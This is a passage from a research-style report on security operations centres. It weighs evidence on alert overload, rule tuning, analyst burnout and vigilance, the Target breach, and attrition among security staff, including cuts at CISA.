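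Yang and colleagues also had the SOC's reports on 11 successful attacks from these years. The SOC found seven of them through network alerts. Account owners noticed two others, and other people or tools found the remaining two. The attackers in these last four cases stole small amounts of data, sent a few phishing emails or ran cryptocurrency software. None of this set off a useful network alert, so a larger or better-rested team reading the same alerts would still have missed it.

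Staff capacity may have mattered more in an attack from November 2021. At 3:42 a.m., an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. No alert fired until 3:44, when the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, by which time it had set off 1,101 alerts. The SOC received 17,839 alerts that day, so most of them concerned something else. The delay of almost three and a half hours fits an overloaded or thinly staffed night shift, but the timing alone doesn't rule out that someone opened the early alerts and misjudged them.

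All of this comes from one SOC, whose network is unusually open because researchers log in from around the world. The data also leave out endpoint alerts, which come from software on individual computers and may matter more to most analysts. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey of SOCs, 85% of analysts named endpoint alerts as their main trigger for a response, according to Channel Post MEA's *42% Of SOCs Lack Strategy For Managing Incoming Data*.

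### The vendors' averages

A 2025 survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI agents that investigate alerts, had 282 respondents. Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* describes them as chief information security officers, SOC leaders and practitioners. They reported an average of 960 alerts a day and left about 40% uninvestigated, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs*.

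Crogl, which also sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 IT and security practitioners in North America for a 2026 report. They averaged 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them, according to CIO Dive. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection software, surveyed 1,450 security professionals and found alert volumes between the two, Techzine reports. Prophet repeated its survey in 2026 with 250 respondents. Prophet's own summary, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), gives the alert volume, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives the share that nobody investigated.

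| Survey | Respondents | Average alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, 2025 | 282 | 960 | about 40% |
| Prophet, 2026 | 250 | nearly 1,000 | 28% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 | 63% |

The Ponemon average is about four and a half times Prophet's. Growth in alerts between 2025 and 2026 does not explain the difference, because Prophet's average barely changed.

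The averages probably differ partly because different kinds of organizations answered the surveys. In Prophet's 2026 survey, the median organization received only about 100 alerts a day, while the mean was about 1,000 because a few very large sites pulled it up. Two surveys can therefore report very different averages if one reached more large companies. But size may not account for the whole gap. In Prophet's 2025 survey, even large enterprises averaged 3,181 alerts a day, well below 4,330.

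Respondents may also have counted different things. Practitioners who helped Alahmadi and colleagues test their questions used "alert" for the output of a single security tool and "alarm" for what the SIEM raises after combining several alerts. Someone counting alerts will report a much larger number than someone counting alarms. At the supercomputing center, monitoring software merged repeated scans from one address into a single alert. When Yang and colleagues counted each target separately, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. The two totals for the same activity differed by a factor of 3.4, compared with about 4.5 between Prophet and Ponemon.

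Relying on respondents' memory adds further error. A chief information security officer who sees a monthly summary and an analyst who works through the alert queue would probably give different numbers for the same SOC, and the surveys combined answers from people in both roles.

The word "investigate" is just as loosely defined. TechSpective reports that the average organization in the Ponemon survey had seven people handling its alerts. If they investigated 37% of 4,330 alerts a day, each person got through about 229, or roughly one every minute and a half in a six-hour working day. In Prophet's 2026 survey, the average investigation took 75 minutes, so one person could finish fewer than five a day. Most of the "investigations" in the Ponemon survey must have been quick looks, while Prophet's respondents seem to have meant something much more thorough.

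The sponsors sell products that promise to examine alerts, so they benefit from reporting that a large share goes unexamined. That doesn't make the figures false, and the supercomputing center's volumes were higher than any average in the table. But a figure such as "63% not investigated" may include duplicates, logging failures and connections that software had already blocked, which a SOC can ignore with little harm. A better measure would be the share of alerts on which no analyst recorded a decision, as defined by Ndichu and colleagues. It would be taken from ticket records and reported separately for alerts that software had already handled.

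In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. The same percentage in the 2025 survey reported breaches tied to ignored alerts. These answers also rely on memory, but they are more direct evidence of whether the backlog is dangerous. They also suggest that the risk per alert is tiny. An organization that ignores 40% of 960 alerts a day ignores about 140,000 a year, so one serious incident a year would mean that nearly all of the ignored alerts had no serious consequence.

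### Small teams and what their managers count

Yang and colleagues say SOCs most commonly have two to ten people, consistent with their partner's team of nine and the Ponemon average of seven. If each employee works 220 eight-hour days a year, keeping one seat filled around the clock takes five employees, so a team of nine averages fewer than two people on duty at a time. If those nine had to look at every alert left after automatic blocking at the supercomputing center, they would have about 11 seconds for each, with no time for investigation, repairs or improving the rules.

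The center's SOC operates at all hours but has more people during the day, and its records of attacks since 2002 reflect this. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. Users may account for some of this pattern, since they are also more likely to notice and report trouble when they are at work. The SOC still discovered about two-thirds of attacks on the day they began.

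Investigating an attack afterwards took much longer, an average of 53 days for the 28 attacks with usable dates. This is elapsed time, including waits for other teams, so it can't be converted into hours of work. But cases do stay open for weeks while new alerts arrive. Of the attacks whose reports named the analysts involved, 65% needed at least two.

Managers rarely measure any of this directly. The managers Kokulu and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on counts and times, such as the number of incidents, tickets per analyst and average response time. Half of the analysts considered their SOC's metrics ineffective, compared with a tenth of the managers. One analyst objected that event counts include false positives and make a SOC appear to be improving. One manager conceded that numbers without impact "do not necessarily tell you anything".

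Counting closed tickets can discourage work that would reduce the load. An analyst who closes 50 false positives gets credit for 50 tickets, while one who spends the day fixing the rule that caused them may get credit for none.

### Fewer alerts from better rules

Security teams can reduce the number of alerts they have to review by changing the rules that generate them. A small number of rules usually generates most of the unhelpful alerts. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied two of the largest customers of a commercial security operations center (SOC), a big educational institution and a mid-sized IT company. Over 390 days, the monitoring software raised about 30 million alerts for the two customers, and the SOC reported 42 incidents. The SOC had about 290,000 rules, but only 791 of those meant to prompt an investigation ever fired, and about 80% of these 791 raised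 less than one alert a day.

Teuwen and Zambon examined 54 of the noisiest rules and drew up six principles, which they checked with two experienced rule writers. Four of the principles reduce noise:

- Detect the malicious act itself where possible, instead of something that often accompanies it.
- Raise an alert only if the attack succeeded.
- Limit how often a rule can fire for the same source or target.
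- Add exceptions for harmless software that looks suspicious.

The other two protect coverage. A rule should match features that stay the same when attackers vary their method, and it should find them wherever they appear in the traffic.

One rule, for example, raised an alert whenever anyone requested the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for building websites. Most of the false positives came from machines that did not run ColdFusion. A better version raises an alert only if the server grants access. Another rule looked for a label that some malware attaches to its web requests. Harmless programs use the same label, and one of them could set off an alert with every request. An exception for that program prevents those false positives.

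To test the principles, a senior analyst at the SOC rewrote a set of noisy rules, and the SOC ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a reduction of 98%, or about 6,200 a day. This is a far larger gain than the one-minute saving per alert that would have balanced the ten-analyst team's workload. But the reduction applies only to alerts from the rewritten rules, and it doesn't measure analysts' time. If analysts had already learned to dismiss these alerts in bulk, removing them would save much less time than the percentage suggests.

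The evidence that the new rules still catch attacks is weaker. On a public dataset of simulated attacks, they detected every successful type of attack that the old rules had detected, and the only detections they lost were of failed attempts. The 27-day live test provided little evidence about coverage because the two organizations, which had 42 incidents in 390 days, would expect only about three in that time. The principles can also conflict. In three of the six groups of rules that Teuwen and Zambon compared, rules that matched more general features of an attack produced significantly more false positives.

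Many SOCs disable noisy rules, and some routinely remove old ones. This SOC would have missed 10 of the 42 incidents if it had removed the rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, because no other rules caught them. One of those rules, last updated in 2014, looked for the web addresses that the Zeus malware generates, and it caught a different infection that generated addresses in a similar way. At the other extreme, four incidents set off only rules less than a week old. The age of a rule is therefore a poor reason to drop it. A manager in Kokulu and colleagues' study reported being able to eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks.

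Even carefully rewritten rules lose some information. The attacker who broke into the supercomputing center's server had scanned the center's network on five separate days about a month earlier, and each scan raised an alert. A rule that fires only after a successful attack would have hidden those warnings, although the SOC did not act on them. Limiting repeated alerts can also hide which machines an attacker tried. Teuwen and Zambon say analysts can look this up in the general traffic logs, but the center keeps its logs for only two years because they take up so much space. An attacker who knows about an exception to a rule may also be able to make malicious traffic fit it.

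The experienced analysts who can rewrite rules well are often the ones a busy SOC can least spare, as in the capability trap that Wiik and colleagues described. Much of the noise also starts with suppliers. Using a tool they built to check the open and commercial rules that the SOC had acquired, Teuwen and Zambon estimated that 96% had no limit on repeated alerts and 85% had no exceptions. Suppliers could add the limits once for all their customers, but exceptions for local software would still need someone who knows the network.

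## How burnt out are security staff, and do tired analysts miss more attacks?

Researchers have measured burnout among security staff several times, mostly in small samples. They have also tested people's attention in simulated monitoring, usually for less than an hour at a time. Very little connects either kind of evidence to real attacks. Articles about burnout in security tend to warn of breaches on the basis of staff surveys. A survey can show that analysts are exhausted, but showing that exhaustion lets attackers in requires a record of which attacks tired and rested analysts caught.

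### Boredom in five SOCs

*Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) reports on four years of fieldwork in two university and three corporate SOCs. An anthropologist trained five students with computer science backgrounds to study a workplace while working in it, and the students then took jobs in the SOCs.

The fieldworkers expected urgent investigations and mostly found boredom. The first burned out within a few weeks. He responded to malware incidents, and for each one he searched 70 gigabytes of daily logs to work out when and where it had happened. Each search took about ten minutes and he did at least 15 a day, so he spent two to three hours a day on work that needed intense focus but no real creativity.

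The group's explanation of burnout, first published in 2015, links four factors: analysts' skills, their empowerment (the access and discretion that managers give them), their creativity in handling unfamiliar cases, and their growth as they learn from those cases. Low skills can start a vicious cycle. A manager won't give an unskilled analyst access to user accounts or permission to depart from the written procedure, so the analyst can't investigate anything unusual and passes it to a higher tier. Routine cases teach the analyst little, so skills stay low and the manager has no reason to trust the analyst with more. Eventually the analyst stops feeling that the job achieves anything, and the repetition becomes exhausting.

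The same links can also work in the analyst's favor. If a manager gradually gives a less skilled analyst more access, the analyst can work on unfamiliar cases and learn from them, which makes it safer to grant more access. Sundaramurthy and colleagues think this improvement can begin with any of the four factors, but that a manager can make a big difference by taking the first step. Managers often don't, because they have to justify the SOC's budget and closed tickets help them do that immediately, unlike a slow investigation that teaches an analyst something.

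The fieldworkers also built a tool that gathered the log data automatically and filled in the ticket. It cut the search from ten minutes to ten seconds, which saved almost two and a half hours over 15 incidents. The manager then told a compliance analyst with little technical background to handle malware incidents too. He was uncomfortable with the task and found the tool too technical until the team redesigned its interface. The tool was a new source of stress for him at first, though it eventually widened his skills.

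This fieldwork is better evidence of how burnout develops than of how common it is. It covers only five workplaces, and computer science students may tire of repetitive work sooner than other recruits. But it shows that burnout can develop without an overwhelming queue, since the first fieldworker's searches took less than half of a normal working day. If the explanation is right, hiring more people to follow the same script would shorten the queue but leave a major cause of burnout in place.

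### What the validated scales found

Several researchers have measured burnout among security staff with questionnaires that psychologists had already tested in other occupations. Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders*, found that 19 of 35 incident responders were burnt out. They combined the responders' answers with data on their digital activity, which doesn't depend on memory or mood. Burnt-out responders had more email activity, more meetings and more collaboration after hours. They often worked more than 40 hours a week and slept badly.

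These patterns fit overload, but they don't show whether the exhaustion or the evening work came first. Working long evenings may exhaust people, but those who are already exhausted may also need the evening to finish what they couldn't do during the day. The sample of 35 is also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from all incident responders, the true burnout rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

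In preliminary results from Cybermindz, an Australian mental health charity, security staff scored considerably worse than frontline healthcare workers on professional efficacy, meaning how well they thought they were doing their jobs. The study was led by Andrew Reeves, who was a research director at the charity, and surveyed 119 security professionals using the Maslach Burnout Inventory, according to Information Age's *Burnout the hidden cyber security threat*. It is the source of the often-repeated claim that security staff are more burnt out than healthcare workers, but efficacy is only one of three dimensions the inventory scores separately, alongside exhaustion and cynicism. The efficacy result may also partly reflect the nature of the work, since a successful defense usually has no visible result like a patient's recovery.

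*The sleepless sentinel* (Reeves, Pattinson and Butavicius, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, examines who was most affected. Gender and job role predicted emotional exhaustion but neither of the other two dimensions of burnout, and female security consultants tended to be more exhausted than male ones. Senior managers slept worse than other staff, and people who slept worse reported more exhaustion. A survey's average exhaustion score could therefore change with the mix of people who answer, even if working conditions stay the same.

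Cybermindz also offers training and has measured burnout before and after it. SecurityBrief UK reports that the share of participants with an "at-risk" efficacy score fell from 11% to 2%. But 125 people completed the burnout questions before the training and only 62 afterwards. If the percentages refer to everyone who answered each time, about 14 people had at-risk scores before the training and one did afterwards. The other 13 may not have returned the second questionnaire.

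The smallest of these samples comes from *Human Performance in Security Operations*, a 2025 workshop paper by Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn. They shared a survey link at a conference in California and got responses from 19 people whose work included security operations. Eighteen were chief information security officers, so we can learn almost nothing from the results about the analysts who read alerts. Every question was optional, and each burnout question got only about seven answers on average.

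Thimmaraju and colleagues report high burnout among 31% to 36% of participants, or 85% to 87% of those who answered enough questions to get a score. Even the second range doesn't match their own counts, in which all seven people with a valid score for personal burnout were burnt out. People who felt exhausted may also have been more willing to answer questions about exhaustion. They write that their result "scientifically validates" the market research on burnout, which is far too much to conclude from 19 people. Respondents also described their work as engaging, and scored higher than a comparison group of office workers on most measures of absorption in a task. They scored slightly lower on sense of control, which would fit Sundaramurthy and colleagues' explanation, but with seven answers the gap means little.

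*Cyber Exodus* analyzed 354,861 Reddit posts, so its results don't depend on who agrees to answer a survey. About three-quarters of the posts came from a forum for system administrators. A language model labeled 12,237 posts as showing at least one symptom of burnout. Exhaustion appeared alongside many kinds of complaint, including short staffing and low pay. Cynicism had no detectable link to a lack of resources, but it did appear with a clash between the writer's values and the employer's, and with disillusionment about technology, which the model found in 43% of cynical posts and 10% of the other posts with symptoms. Two human coders often disagreed about which posts were cynical, so these percentages are rough. The findings still suggest that hiring could relieve exhaustion without doing much about cynicism, the symptom that most often accompanied talk of leaving.

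The study also found no reliable evidence that burnout posts became more common after weeks in which many severe software flaws became public. This is some evidence against the idea that each surge of urgent patching increases burnout, but a week-by-week test can't detect exhaustion that builds up over many months.

### Why the polls give higher numbers

Commercial polls reach many more people but usually ask much less about burnout. *Addressing cybersecurity burnout in 2025* (2025), from the security vendor Sophos, describes a survey of 5,000 IT and cybersecurity professionals in 17 countries, in which 76% said they had experienced "cyber fatigue or burnout" during the previous year. The 76% includes everyone who answered "occasionally", so a person who had a few bad weeks counts the same as one who was exhausted all year. Respondents also decided for themselves what fatigue and burnout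 meant.

Gartner's *How Do Cybersecurity Leaders Address Employee Burnout?* reports that 56% of 144 leaders had at least one security employee who experienced burnout in the past year. The share of employees who burnt out could be much lower. If every leader had a team of 20 and each employee had a 4% chance of burning out, about 56% of leaders would have at least one case.

Gartner also asked the 80 leaders with burnt-out staff to choose up to three main causes. The most common choice was unrealistic expectations, at 54%, while only 14% chose alert fatigue. The question covered all security employees, many of whom never handle alerts, so alert fatigue could still be a major cause among tier 1 analysts. Leaders may also miss causes that their staff would name, since 73% had learned of the burnout by observing it and only 21% by hearing about it from an employee.

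Poll results often reappear in academic papers, where they can look like independent research. *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied 106 job advertisements for SOC roles, but its abstract opens by claiming that 71% of practitioners report burnout and 24% plan to leave cybersecurity. The first figure comes from a 2023 report by Tines, which sells automation software, and the second from a poll for Devo, which sells SIEM software.

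Burnout is clearly common enough that researchers find it wherever they look. But we can't tell from these studies what share of SOC analysts are burnt out, because few analysts have been assessed with validated scales and the larger polls define burnout too loosely.

### Forty minutes of watching

Whether tired analysts miss more attacks depends partly on how well they can sustain attention. During the Second World War, British radar operators began missing submarines after about half an hour at their screens, despite their training and motivation. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this effect by having observers watch for occasional double jumps of a clock pointer. Their detection rate fell by 10% within 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only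 three simulations that test it in security monitoring.

In the earliest study, McIntire and colleagues asked 20 military and civilian cyber defenders to complete four 40-minute sessions. The defenders memorized three suspicious combinations of internet address and port number, then watched for them in a stream of text. At the same time, they watched a graph of network traffic and pressed a button if the traffic crossed a red line. Over time, their performance declined and their blinking and pupil size changed.

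Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested how the pace of the work and the rarity of attacks affect detection. They gave 24 volunteers from an American air force base and the surrounding area 15 minutes of training, then had each watch a list of addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. A new line appeared at the top either eight or 16 times a minute. If an entry in it matched one already on the screen, the match represented an attack, and the volunteer had to press the space bar within three seconds. Either 5% or 20% of new lines contained an attack. Six people worked under each of the four combinations of pace and attack frequency.

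| Updates a minute | Updates with an attack | Detected, minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |

Average detection stayed at about 80% for the first half hour and then fell to 69%. The group with frequent attacks at the faster pace did not decline, although the differences between the groups' declines were not statistically significant. Some of the percentages are also based on very few attacks. In the slower group with rare attacks, the six volunteers saw 24 attacks between them in each ten-minute period, so the fall from 96% to 75% means they caught 18 instead of 23.

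The pace of work had a larger effect than time. Volunteers caught 89% of attacks at eight updates a minute and 66% at 16. Sawyer and colleagues point out that the pace in a real team depends on how much activity arrives and how many people share it. At these rates, one person watching 16 updates a minute would miss about 34 of every 100 attacks, while two people watching half of the updates each would miss about 11. This is the closest the laboratory evidence comes to showing a direct effect of staffing on detection.

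The experiment may still exaggerate what happens in a SOC. It counted any response after three seconds as a failure, so some of the "missed" attacks may only have been slow responses. Most alerts in a SOC stay in a queue until someone opens them, and an analyst who falls behind can take longer over a difficult one. The researchers acknowledged that software could have found the matching numbers, but they intended the task to represent a new kind of attack that software couldn't yet recognize.

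Guidetti and colleagues doubt that such short tasks represent a working day. They cite research on active-duty cyber defenders who worked 10.5 hours a day with very few breaks, and suggest that a 40-minute experiment might have felt like a rest. Longer hours could make the decline much worse. But analysts do more varied work than the volunteers did, and switching from monitoring to investigating may restore some of their attention.

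The experiments also measured a different kind of fatigue from burnout. Sawyer and colleagues compared people near the start of a session with the same people half an hour later, not burnt-out analysts with healthy ones. Their result therefore can't be combined with a burnout survey to estimate how many attacks burnt-out staff miss.

### Rare attacks are hard to see even for rested people

People also become worse at finding something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested it in 2018 using simulated office email. Each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were malicious. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the 1% group, and detection fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. According to Kaspersky, which sells security software, all 33 participants were students. Each student in the 1% group saw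 about three malicious messages, so a few mistakes could have a large effect on the result.

The prevalence effect doesn't require fatigue. A rested analyst who has closed hundreds of harmless alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The effect is therefore poor evidence that fatigue causes misses, although it is good evidence that people are an imperfect last check on rare events.

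It can also reduce the benefit of better tools. Suppose attackers send 100 malicious emails and staff catch 80% of them, so 20 succeed. A filter is then added that blocks 90 of the 100 before anyone sees them. Two of the remaining 10 would succeed if staff still caught 80%, but four would succeed if staff caught only 60% because malicious emails had become so rare. The filter would still cut successful attacks from 20 to four, but two of those four would result from the decline in people's attention.

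Removing false positives has the opposite effect. After rule changes like those that Teuwen and Zambon tested, a larger share of the remaining alerts would deserve attention. Analysts would have more time for each alert and might also read it more carefully. Attackers could try to reverse this by flooding a SOC with harmless activity that triggers alerts, which Guidetti and colleagues call a prevalence denial attack. This attack could succeed even while analysts were still opening every alert, whereas the attacker that Shah and colleagues simulated had to exceed the team's capacity.

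Conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a SOC. The lowest rate Sawyer and Hancock tested was 1%, a hundred times the share of alerts that came from successful attacks at the supercomputing center Yang and colleagues studied. Results from 33 students are not enough to estimate how people would perform at a rate that low. Analysts also look up addresses, compare logs and ask colleagues, so they may still catch an attack they misjudge at first.

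### Stress among cyber operators

In 2018, Josiah Dykstra and Celeste Lyn Paul published the Cyber Operations Stress Survey, which they developed to measure stress and fatigue during cyber operations. Thimmaraju and colleagues suggest using it to study particular security tasks or missions, which general burnout questionnaires can't do. Like those questionnaires, it records how people feel, not how many attacks they catch.

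Dykstra and Paul later contributed to *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (Rangarajan, Nobles and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with ten former cyber operators at the US National Security Agency who had spent an average of 8.4 years in the role. Six mentioned effects on their sleep, and some still slept badly years after leaving. Yet eight spoke enthusiastically about the purpose of the work, and none regarded their time there negatively. Rangarajan and colleagues suggest that this devotion may have hidden the harm or kept people in the job too long. A survey that measures only job satisfaction could miss burnout among people like these.

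The paper also states that tired, stressed operators "will not make optimal decisions" during risky operations. That is plausible, but the interviews did not measure anyone's decisions. The operators carried out missions for an intelligence agency, which is very different from working through an alert queue.

### Target's unheeded alerts

The best-known example of a security team not acting on an alert is the 2013 breach of Target, an American retailer, in which attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers. A 2014 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reported that FireEye's detection software raised an alert on November 30, as the attackers installed the malware that would send the card data out of the network. Target's monitoring staff in Bangalore saw the alert and notified the SOC in Minneapolis, which did not stop the attack. Target confirmed the breach only after federal investigators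 contacted it in mid-December.

Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, somebody looked at the alert and made the wrong decision, rather than leaving it unread in a backlog. The same may have happened during the night attack on the supercomputing center.

Fatigue could explain a hasty decision, since November 30 was the Saturday after Thanksgiving, in the busiest shopping period of the year. But Bloomberg Businessweek also reported that the software was new, that the security team had turned off its automatic malware deletion, and that the SOC's manager had left in October. The team may have distrusted the new software, or nobody may have been clearly responsible for following up a warning from Bangalore. Turnover may also have contributed, though the manager's departure before the breach doesn't show that it caused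 the breach.

To decide between these explanations, we would need the shift records, the number of similar alerts that day and the reasons staff gave at the time. The public accounts don't include enough of this to blame fatigue, but they do suggest a rule that would help whether or not a team is tired. When a serious malware alert reaches the second team, staff would have to isolate the affected machine unless a named person recorded a reason not to.

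### From burnout to breaches

No sound published study appears to link measured burnout or staff turnover to later breaches. This gap is the weakest part of the argument that exhausted staff limit defense. Thimmaraju and colleagues wanted to test whether healthier staff make a SOC more effective, but they had no access to performance records and knew of no public dataset they could have used instead.

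Polls instead record people's opinions about what caused past breaches. In the Devo poll cited in Thimmaraju and colleagues' study of job advertisements, 83% of IT security professionals said that they or someone in their department had made errors due to burnout that led to a breach. The question covers the whole department over an unspecified period, so ten colleagues could all be describing the same incident. It also asks respondents to identify the cause of an error that somebody else may have made, and they may be more comfortable blaming burnout than carelessness or a lack of skill.

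HR Leader's *Burnout and fatigue directly contribute towards cyber security breaches* claims causation in its title, but it too relies on a survey. It reports that 17% of companies responded much more slowly to serious incidents and attributes this to burnout and fatigue. A company could check its response times against its records, but blaming burnout for the delay is still a judgment.

*Cyber Exodus* cites an IBM figure that comes closer to measuring harm. On average, breaches cost $1.76 million more at organizations with severe shortages of security staff than at those with little or no shortage. But all the organizations compared had suffered a breach, so the figure doesn't show whether understaffed ones are breached more often. It also measures staff shortages, not burnout. An organization that can't fill its security posts may also have old systems, a small budget or poor managers,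 any of which could make a breach more expensive.

Serious breaches are too rare for a small study to show whether burnout causes more of them. If burnout raised an organization's yearly chance of a serious breach from 5% to 7.5%, a study would need nearly 1,500 organizations with burnt-out security teams and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard sample-size formula. It would have to measure burnout before any breaches, because a breach can itself exhaust staff. It would also have to separate the effect of burnout from that of bad management, which may both tire staff and leave systems unpatched.

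To test whether tired analysts miss more attacks, a SOC could insert realistic test alerts into its normal queue and record whether analysts investigated or closed them, how long each analyst had been on shift, and how each had recently scored on a burnout scale. About 300 test alerts in each condition would probably be enough to detect a drop from 80% detection among rested analysts to 70% among tired ones, though the test might need somewhat more because each analyst would see several. Comparing the same analysts at different times would rule out many differences between people and employers as explanations. Red teams already stage attacks, so some SOCs could begin by recording who was on duty during each exercise and how many hours they had worked.

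## How many defenders leave, and what does a departure cost?

Burnout may also weaken a defense by driving people out. Departures should be easier to count than missed attacks, but most published figures cover people who are thinking of leaving rather than people who have left. The effect of a departure also depends on where the person goes. An analyst who moves from a hospital to a bank weakens the hospital's team but strengthens the bank's. One who retires or retrains as a teacher no longer defends any network. If a company lays off an analyst and eliminates the job, its team stays smaller, but the analyst may soon be protecting another network.

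In the ten-analyst example, the team lost four analyst-months to vacancy and three to learning with each departure. If the leaver starts another security job straight away, the field loses only the three months of learning. If a fifth of all security staff changed jobs this way each year, the field would lose 5% of its working time, even if nobody left the profession.

Job changes also tend to move people toward employers that pay well, as happened when industry hired away DFN-CERT's staff. If an analyst leaves a town's overstretched team for a bank whose team has time to spare, the town will take much longer to handle its alerts, while the bank will handle its own only slightly faster.

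### Thinking about leaving

*The Life and Times of Cybersecurity Professionals, Volume VIII* (Marks, 2026) reports a survey of 380 members of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), which commissioned the work from the research firm Omdia. Over the previous 12 to 18 months, 17% had regularly thought about leaving their job and another 30% had occasionally. Of these two groups combined, 20% had regularly considered leaving the profession and 37% had occasionally.

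Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than half of cyber workers were thinking about leaving the industry, but ISSA's *Life and Times of The Cybersecurity Professional VIII* (2026) shows that the figure, 57%, applies only to people who had already thought of leaving their job. About 27% of all respondents had considered leaving the industry, and only about 9% had considered it regularly. Stress was the most common reason, at 53%, but 30% of those considering an exit said they were close to retirement age.

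A survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search found that only 34% of security professionals planned to stay with their current employer, according to Hunt Scanlon's *New IANS and Artico Search Report Finds Only 34 Percent of Cybersecurity* (2026), which gives no sample size. But only 43% were actively considering a job change within 12 months, so nearly a quarter neither planned to stay nor were actively considering a move. As a recruiter, Artico Search also has an interest in employers worrying about turnover.

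In a 2025 survey of 3,800 people by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 47% said that colleagues were leaving because of stress. The figure rose to 52% in 2026, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026). The 2026 survey had only 1,800 respondents, so some of the rise may come from a different mix of people. Both surveys also rely on people who stayed to explain why others left. Someone who resigns may mention a better offer to the manager and stress to friends, and either account could be incomplete.

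None of these surveys tracked whether respondents actually left. They also didn't cover programmers or network engineers, so they can't show whether security staff are more likely to leave than other technical workers.

### Why tenure is not an attrition rate

In the SANS Institute's annual survey of SOCs, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), 31% of respondents said staff stay three to five years, the most common answer, and 4% said more than ten years. Elastic, which sells SIEM software, sponsored the survey.

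For a team of stable size, the attrition rate this implies depends on what respondents meant. If they meant that the average person stays three to five years before leaving, then between 20% and 33% of the team leaves each year. But they may have meant how long their current colleagues have been there so far. If everyone stays for the same length of time, staff are on average halfway through, so complete stays would last six to ten years and the attrition rate would be only 10% to 17%.

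Average tenure can also be long even when a few posts turn over quickly. Suppose eight members of a ten-person team have been there for six years, while the other two posts change hands every six months. Average tenure is almost five years, yet four people leave each year, an attrition rate of 40%. The long-serving members may be the engineers and senior investigators, while the two unstable posts may be the night shift.

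Average tenure can rise while a team shrinks. During a hiring freeze, no newcomers lower the average, and everyone who stays gains a year of tenure each year. A new SOC has short average tenure even if nobody has ever left. An analyst who moves from the alert queue to the same company's engineering team ends their tenure in the SOC but still helps defend the company.

The 20% attrition in the ten-analyst example is therefore plausible, but so are rates of 10% or 40%. The tenure data suggest that fewer people leave than consider leaving. If the 43% in the IANS survey who were considering a move all left within a year, and the same share left every year, the average stay would be little more than two years.

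### A third of an agency

Some of the clearest recent figures on actual departures come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. Its headcount fell from 3,387 before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to 2,389 in mid-December, according to a chart that CyberScoop says a Democratic congressman entered into a hearing record. That is a net loss of 998 people in eleven months, equal to 29% of the starting headcount or about 35% of the average headcount. More people than that left if the agency hired anyone during that time.

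At the same hearing, the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, gave its attrition rate for the year as 7.5%, which would be about 217 people. Both figures can be right only if his rate left out most of the departures or covered a different period. The definition of attrition could easily matter, because the 998 included people who quit, people the agency laid off and people it transferred, 65 of them by forced reassignment to other agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) also mentions buyouts, in which an employer pays people to resign. A buyout is voluntary on paper, but many who accept one may expect to lose their jobs otherwise.

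The loss to national defense is probably not 998 defenders, because CISA also works on physical infrastructure and emergency communications, and some of those who left may now do security work elsewhere. But one CISA employee can help many organizations at once. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) mentions the departure of David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware. A company that hired someone like him would gain a skilled employee, but other potential victims would no longer get the warnings.

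*Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) reports that the losses were mainly senior career officials. Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator that they had experienced "reduced responsiveness and support" from the agency. Critics of the cuts collected these accounts, which do not measure response times or breaches. In August 2026 a group of Democratic representatives asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the effects. Their letter (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026) cites reports that nearly 1,000 people had already left or been removed from active service by mid-2025. If so, most of the departures happened within about six months, leaving little time for those people to pass on what they knew.

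Rebuilding has been much slower. In March 2026, CISA announced plans to hire more than 300 people, and in June the secretary of homeland security promised to refill about 600 jobs. By September, the agency had hired about 250 people, but they were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). If all 250 started work and nobody else had left since December, the agency would be back to 78% of its original size. The administration's 2027 budget proposed further cuts of up to 766 full-time employees, according to Axios, or nearly 900 positions, according to Greig.

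### Layoffs and frozen posts

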